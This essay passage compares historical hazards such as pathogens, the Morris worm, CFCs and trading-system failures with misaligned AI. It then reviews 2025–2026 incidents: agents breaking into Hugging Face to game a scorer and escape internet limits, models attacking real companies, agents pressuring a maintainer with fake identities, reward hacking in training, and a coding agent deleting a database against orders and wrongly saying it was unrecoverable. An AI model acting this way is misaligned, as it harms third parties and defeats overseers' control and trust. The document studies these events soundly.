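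Introduced species can be just as hard to recall. In 1859 an Australian landowner received about two dozen rabbits from England for hunting, and within about 50 years rabbits had spread across most of the continent. In 1950 the government released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. But the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance, milder strains of the virus became dominant, and the population partly recovered. Natural selection had made the rabbits harder to control without any intent on their part.

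People do sometimes remove an introduced species. Sealing and whaling ships brought rats to South Georgia, where the rats ate seabird eggs and chicks. Between 2011 and 2015, a conservation charity dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait from helicopters, and by 2018 surveyors could find no rats. The project cost about £10 million and worked partly because new rats could not reach the island over land.

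Researchers have also stopped work on one possible pathogen before anybody made it. Mirror bacteria would be copies of existing bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems wouldn't recognise them. Nielsen reports that many scientists who had been working towards mirror life published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They stopped without needing a disaster to persuade them, but they gave up much less than AI companies would.

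#### The Morris worm

Software can spread in a similar way. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He testified that he wanted to see how widely it could spread, and that it spread far faster than he expected (Los Angeles Times, *Student Tells How 'Worm' Went Wild*, 1990).

*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that the worm used two software flaws and weak passwords to reach up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the internet. Each copy used computing power, so machines with many copies slowed down or crashed.

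The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris foresaw that an administrator could protect a computer by making it always report that it did, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that report. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. After Morris saw what was happening, a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help.

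University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. The clean-up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. GAO found no permanent damage, but warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. The worm was therefore easy to recover from partly because Morris had not tried to destroy anything. It also could not look for new ways in after experts closed the old ones.

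### Side effects that nobody wanted

People ran every factory that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but none of them wanted to damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers adopted these chemicals from around 1930 for refrigerators, and later for spray cans, partly because they didn't catch fire or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third.

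Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and within a few decades countries had phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty covers. The ozone layer that these chemicals damaged is recovering through natural processes, which take longer. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, almost 80 years after the treaty.

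Global warming has been much harder to correct. Nielsen recounts that Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, two leading scientists of the early twentieth century, reached opposite conclusions about whether people could warm the climate because they trusted different simple models. Better models and observations produced today's consensus only in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Even if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, temperatures would stay high for centuries unless they also removed it from the air.

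Fossil fuels are harder to replace than CFCs were, because most of the economy depends on them, while CFCs were limited to one group of products. Both cases count against the idea that human direction makes a technology safe. Refrigerator factories, for example, contributed to ozone damage while people were in control of them.

### Trading programs

Trading programs can do damage before people understand what is happening. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators later found that the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

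The sale helped set off the Flash Crash. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Stocks regained most of their losses that afternoon. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 per cent away from earlier ones, but investors who had sold at a smaller discount kept their losses.

On 1 August 2012, one of the eight servers at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, sent out millions of unintended orders while processing 212 customer orders. A technician had installed new software on the other seven servers, but this one still had old code that nobody meant to use. Knight's staff couldn't find the cause, and at one point they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old code too.

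It took about 45 minutes to stop the trading, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks affected. A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million, but a competitor took it over the following year, and Knight never became independent again. The financial system recovered easily.

Knight Capital's engineers had the authority to stop the company's trading system from the first minute, and the system did nothing to resist them. They still took 45 minutes to stop it because they didn't know which part to switch off.

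### What a capable AI agent would combine

Some earlier dangers did harm without human direction, but they had few ways to respond when people tried to stop them. The table below also includes corporations and states, which can respond much more flexibly.

| Case | Acts without human direction? | Chooses among many means? | Adapts when people try to stop it? | How people stopped it | What they got back |
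|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | No | By refusing to launch | Nothing, once a warhead explodes |
| Perimeter | Perhaps, once switched on | No | No | By leaving it off | Never used |
| Pathogens | Yes | No | Yes, by evolution | Vaccination ended smallpox, but nobody recalled the 1977 flu | Safety from smallpox, but not the dead |
| Introduced species | Yes | Very few | Yes, mostly by evolution | Poison on South Georgia, only partly in Australia | Many seabirds, but no extinct species |
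| Morris worm | Yes | A few fixed ones | Only as Morris had programmed | Experts removed it within two days at most sites | Nearly everything except time and money |
| Ozone loss | People ran the factories | No | No, though some producers objected | A treaty | Most of the ozone, by about 2066 |
| Global warming | People burn the fuel | No | No, though some producers object | Not yet stopped | Little for centuries |
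| Flash Crash | Yes, for minutes | No | No | A five-second pause | Most of the market's losses |
| Knight Capital | Yes, for 45 minutes | No | No | Staff stopped the servers | Very little of the firm's money |
| Corporations and states | No | Yes | Yes | Laws, strikes, revolts and wars | It varies greatly |
| Misaligned superhuman AI (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by planning | Disputed | Disputed |

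The combination in the last row matters because many of the recoveries depended on the threat lacking an ability. University experts could defeat the Morris worm by repairing the flaws it used because it could not search for new ones. If the worm had been able to invent new attacks as quickly as the experts repaired the old flaws, they might have needed much more than two days. The smallpox vaccine kept working because the virus could not study it.

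The last row describes a system that nobody has built, although the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could already find their own means to a goal. Such a system would be more fragile than a rabbit as long as it depended on people for chips and electricity.

The ability to choose can also make a system easier to control. Developers can train an AI system, explain a mistake to it or ask it to stop, none of which is possible with smallpox, and a system whose objective included their approval might comply. Whether the ability to plan makes a system more dangerous therefore depends heavily on its objective. Nielsen thinks the more basic danger is the power AI confers, whether people or machines use it.

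### Corporations and states

Corporations and states resemble the hypothetical AI more than any virus does. They pursue objectives such as profit or military strength that differ from what most people want, and they can make long-term plans to avoid correction. They can also do things that no individual could, such as building an airliner. If they haven't permanently disempowered humanity, perhaps AI systems won't either.

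Leaded petrol shows how long correction can take. American companies began selling it in 1923, and by the end of 1924 several workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. The industry defended the product for decades. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Nielsen counts leaded petrol among the few innovations that existing institutions struggled to manage. The phase-out came too late for children whose brains the lead had already damaged.

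The East India Company is a more extreme example. English merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Two centuries later it ruled much of India, collected taxes there and had an army of more than 200,000 men, most of them Indian. In 1857 a large part of the army rebelled. Britain crushed the rebellion and then took India away from the company, but Indians did not regain their independence until 1947.

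The company fell because it couldn't rule without people who might turn against it. States have the same weakness. In August 1991, hardline officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Like Petrov, members of an elite security unit could choose whether to follow instructions. They refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

An AI system that could run factories and weapons without people would not depend on workers and soldiers who can refuse orders. Its copies might also have fewer reasons to quarrel than human managers. But human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Soldiers and officials have carried out many massacres they could have refused to join. An AI system whose developers had successfully trained it to refuse such orders might be safer than an obedient army.

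The comparison with corporations is therefore reassuring mainly about systems that still depend on people. Nielsen also doubts that it is safe for people to depend on the systems. He points out that Facebook or X would be hard to turn off even if they did society more harm than good, because so many powerful interests have become attached to them. Their users and advertisers would resist correction even if the software had no plan to make them do so.

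### Conquest and colonisation

People who worry about AI often compare it with European conquest, which shows that a small group can defeat a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he took the capital of an empire with millions of subjects. Nielsen writes that colonial powers often destroyed or oppressed people out of indifference rather than malice, because those people were in the way.

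Conquests such as Spain's defeat of the Aztecs are weaker evidence that superior intelligence causes one side to win. The Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had steel, guns and horses, and the smallpox they brought killed a huge number of people during the war, including an emperor. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, mostly from peoples who hated Aztec rule, and Spaniards made up only a small part of his army in the final siege.

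Cortés's allies make the analogy more worrying in one way, because an AI system might also recruit people who hoped to use it against their enemies. But the few hundred Spaniards did not defeat an empire alone. If the Tlaxcalans, who became his most important allies, had kept fighting him as they did at first, he would probably have lost.

Famous conquests are also a biased sample, so someone who predicted from Cortés alone would overestimate how often better-armed newcomers win. In 1528 another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez, led about 300 men into Florida. Hunger, disease, shipwreck and attacks destroyed the expedition, and four survivors reached Spanish Mexico eight years later.

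Another difference is that the Spanish came from outside. Like the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's comparison, the Aztecs had no say in what the newcomers were like, and ships could bring more soldiers from places the Aztecs couldn't reach. AI systems are developed inside the society they might threaten, so people can shape them. But this also gives the systems access to that society's networks and institutions, whereas Cortés had to fight for access.

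Conquerors usually needed the people they conquered to farm, mine and pay taxes. Colonial rule was often murderous, but this need gave rulers some reason to keep their subjects alive and later gave those subjects some power to resist. An AI system that could replace human labour would have less reason to keep people alive, so the analogy with conquest may understate the danger.

Some societies also learned quickly enough to defend themselves. Ethiopia bought large numbers of modern rifles from Europe and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Ethiopian soldiers could use the rifles as well as Italians could, so buying them removed much of Italy's advantage. People who faced a superhuman AI could not close the gap as easily, because its advantage would be its ability to plan. They might have to rely on other AI systems, which would help only if those systems were on their side.

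## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. This attack and several smaller incidents let us check parts of the argument against real events. For each one, it helps to know what the system was trying to achieve; whether the harm was an aim, a means or a side effect; who stopped it and how quickly; and what they could not undo.

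### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can break into software. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody had intended this. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

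Three outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

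#### What the agents wanted

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the flags.

The attack grew out of this effort. Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven agents mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

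OpenAI says instead that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a passing score, which OpenAI used as a proxy for skill. The difference matters more for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet might have stopped an agent that wanted answers, but not one that wanted to learn about the scorer.

Nobody has reported an agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent had access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to use it because of the ethical risk. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request data, and apparently dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be manipulating a person.

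The agents therefore broke in to get a better score, and the trouble this caused Hugging Face was a side effect. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but such scruples rarely stopped them. One justified going ahead by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about such behaviour, none of which did.

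#### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the ExploitGym agents did almost the opposite of what Russell's coffee robot would do. They risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to learn something useful to the others. Other agents recruited them for these experiments and sometimes pressured them to keep their promises.

Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of computing time or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Some also wrote that they wanted to help their peers. The agent that set up the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more time left.

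This counts against the idea that every capable agent will try to preserve itself. It is less reassuring about whether people could correct such agents, because when many copies share an objective, the others can keep pursuing it after one is shut down. Switching off the first agent after it had passed on its notes would have achieved little.

#### How people stopped it

OpenAI's technical report describes signs of trouble going back to May.

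| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet against the rules | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service that they had already taken control of | OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed testing |
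| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI contacted it to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
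| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and stopped the tests |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Different teams saw different signs. The incident responders did not realise in early July that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

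Luck may also have helped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process ended them unexpectedly, but don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI, the agents' principal, found out a week later.

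#### What nobody could undo

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They stored parts of that data in public places. Hugging Face could replace its passwords and keys, and OpenAI could rebuild its computers, but nobody can be sure of making copied information secret again. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and nothing in its report suggests damage on the scale of what Stix and colleagues call a bounded loss of control.

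The evidence about the agents' motives also has a weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They say they can't rule out that it misled them, and they found that it sometimes judged the agents too charitably. This hardly affects the count of messages, but it matters more for their finding that agents often tried to fool automated checks and rarely tried to deceive people.

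#### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine to change the time and also received a reward. Such attempts became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

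Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that would take over computers to change a timestamp. But training rewarded results, and some tasks had no legitimate solution, so the agents could get results on them only by breaking the rules. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The breach is good evidence for the first step of the argument, that a system can acquire an objective its principals would reject. It also shows that such an objective can come from ordinary flaws in training tasks.

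### Anthropic's agents mistook real companies for a simulation

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. In six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests. While looking for hidden flags, as instructed, the models attacked real companies that they took to be part of the exercise. The break-ins were again a means to a good result. But unlike many of the ExploitGym agents, these models did not know that they were attacking real companies.

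Three different models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
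- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

One of the organisations that Mythos 5 harmed was a security company that happened to run the software. The model took the company's login details and used them to get further into its systems. The model had not known the company existed when it published the software, so the first harm was a side effect, but the later intrusion was a means to the model's goal.

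A public software registry's automatic defences removed the harmful software after about an hour, but Anthropic found the break-ins only when it went looking in July, about three months after the first one. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had detected them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. As with Hugging Face, the organisations could change their passwords but could not take back the data the models had accessed.

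Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This assessment fits Mythos 5 and the research model better than Opus 4.7, which continued after it recognised a real company. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three cases that nobody designed as a comparison.

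Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company that runs tests on this scale will still see such events, because small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. However, the same misconfiguration caused all six, so the runs were not independent, and correcting it would have prevented them all.

### The British tests put pressure on a real person

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar incident a few days later, in the 122 test runs that Schneier compared to the behaviour of genies. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what the agents can do. The institute had not explicitly told the agents what they mustn't do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

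In the most troubling case, agents tried to put malicious code into a freely available software project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting the code. They did this to solve their cybersecurity challenge, and nothing suggests that they bore the maintainer any ill will.

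The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and, according to Cyber Daily, began investigating within an hour. AISI wrote in its technical paper that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026). There may have been nothing to undo apart from the maintainer's wasted time.

These tests began four days after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Even an institute whose job is to study such risks took three days to discover that its own agents were targeting real people. But its monitoring detected the activity before any attempt succeeded, which is much better than OpenAI or Anthropic managed.

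### A coding agent deleted a company's records

The other incidents took place in tests of hacking ability, but one in July 2025 happened during ordinary software development. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

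The agent's aim is unclear. It seems to have mistaken an empty result for a fault and tried to fix it. It later wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can write this without anything like panic having occurred. The deletion did not help with Lemkin's project, so it looks more like a blunder than a goal or a useful step towards one.

Nobody stopped the agent, because the deletion was over before Lemkin knew about it. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the records for good. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate live data from the data its agent works on.

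METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Whether capable systems fail coherently

The argument for irreversible harm concerns a system that consistently pursues the wrong outcome. A system whose mistakes vary from one attempt to the next can also do damage, but those mistakes would be less likely to add up to a permanent loss of human control. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more common.

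Their method splits a model's errors into two parts. Suppose that the right setting for a safety threshold is 50, and that engineers ask a system to choose the setting many times. If $x$ is its choice, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-50)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[x]-50\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

Bias measures how far a system's average choice is from the right one, and variance measures how much its choices differ from each other. If the right choice is 50, a system that always chooses 60 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A system that chooses 40 half the time and 60 the other half also has an error of 100, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", so the first system scores 0 and the second scores 1.

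Researchers gave models science questions, coding problems and questions about safety, and repeated each one many times. The longer the models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

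Lemkin's case fits this picture well, but the Hugging Face attack fits it only in part. Agents crashed their own machines, impersonated one another by accident and made confident predictions that proved false. The whole project was based on a mistaken belief about the scorer. Yet hundreds of agents worked towards the same goal for days, divided up the work, and achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even long-running agents could not have achieved alone.

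One possible reason is that the group corrected some of its members' mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that combining many attempts at a question makes the result more coherent. The agents on the message board did something similar when they repeated each other's experiments before relying on the results. Measurements of single models answering questions may therefore underestimate how coherent a large group can be.

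A system's answers can also vary while its goal stays the same, just as a chess player who chooses a different opening in every game may be trying equally hard to win each time. Agents might try many methods, most of them poor, and still all be pursuing a passing score. To find out whether a system has a stable wrong objective, researchers would need to check whether its different methods lead towards the same result.

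### What has changed since February 2026

In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them.

Five months later, agents exploited loopholes on a much larger scale. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents found previously unknown software flaws. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having a high level of control over several clusters of machines.

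Anthropic's models mistook real companies for a test and behaved worse as a result. Researchers had worried that a model might notice a test and behave better than it would in real use.

None of this shows that the February judgement was wrong. The agents ran on their developers' computers and stopped when the developers ended their runs. In Anthropic's three incidents, no model copied itself to other machines. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents treated this as a technical fault and waited for the service to come back. A system would need to be far more capable than this to escape human control permanently. But the judgement relied partly on systems being poor at acting alone over long periods, and the July agents were better at this than many people had expected.

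### How much the containment proves

Sceptics can point out that nearly all of these incidents happened in faulty or unusually permissive tests. Developers had switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks or given models false information about the internet. In early experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its public coding product could reduce its models' tendency to break into forbidden systems by more than 99 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

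This is a serious point about the public products, but it is less reassuring about development, because companies have to test a model without safeguards to learn what it can do. The most capable systems therefore run first where there is the least protection. Impossible tasks can also come up in ordinary office work. In May, an OpenAI agent tried to break through its restrictions because a spreadsheet task depended on links that it could not open.

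The developers showed that they could halt training and hold back a release. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These decisions delayed the company's work and probably cost it a good deal of money, and no published account describes a model that tried to prevent them.

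The incidents are strong evidence that people can correct today's systems once they know about a problem, but weaker evidence that they will find out in time. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into might never have found out. The agents were also easy to notice in some ways. They overloaded a shared service, left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could read them, and made little effort to hide from people. Nobody knows whether a more capable system would be as easy to notice.

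A METR investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the Flash Crash suggests a more hopeful comparison, in which a frightening but recoverable failure leads to better safeguards. OpenAI added safeguards after July, but on 20 September an agent in a training run again got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the training of its most capable models, this time before any outside company had reported a break-in.
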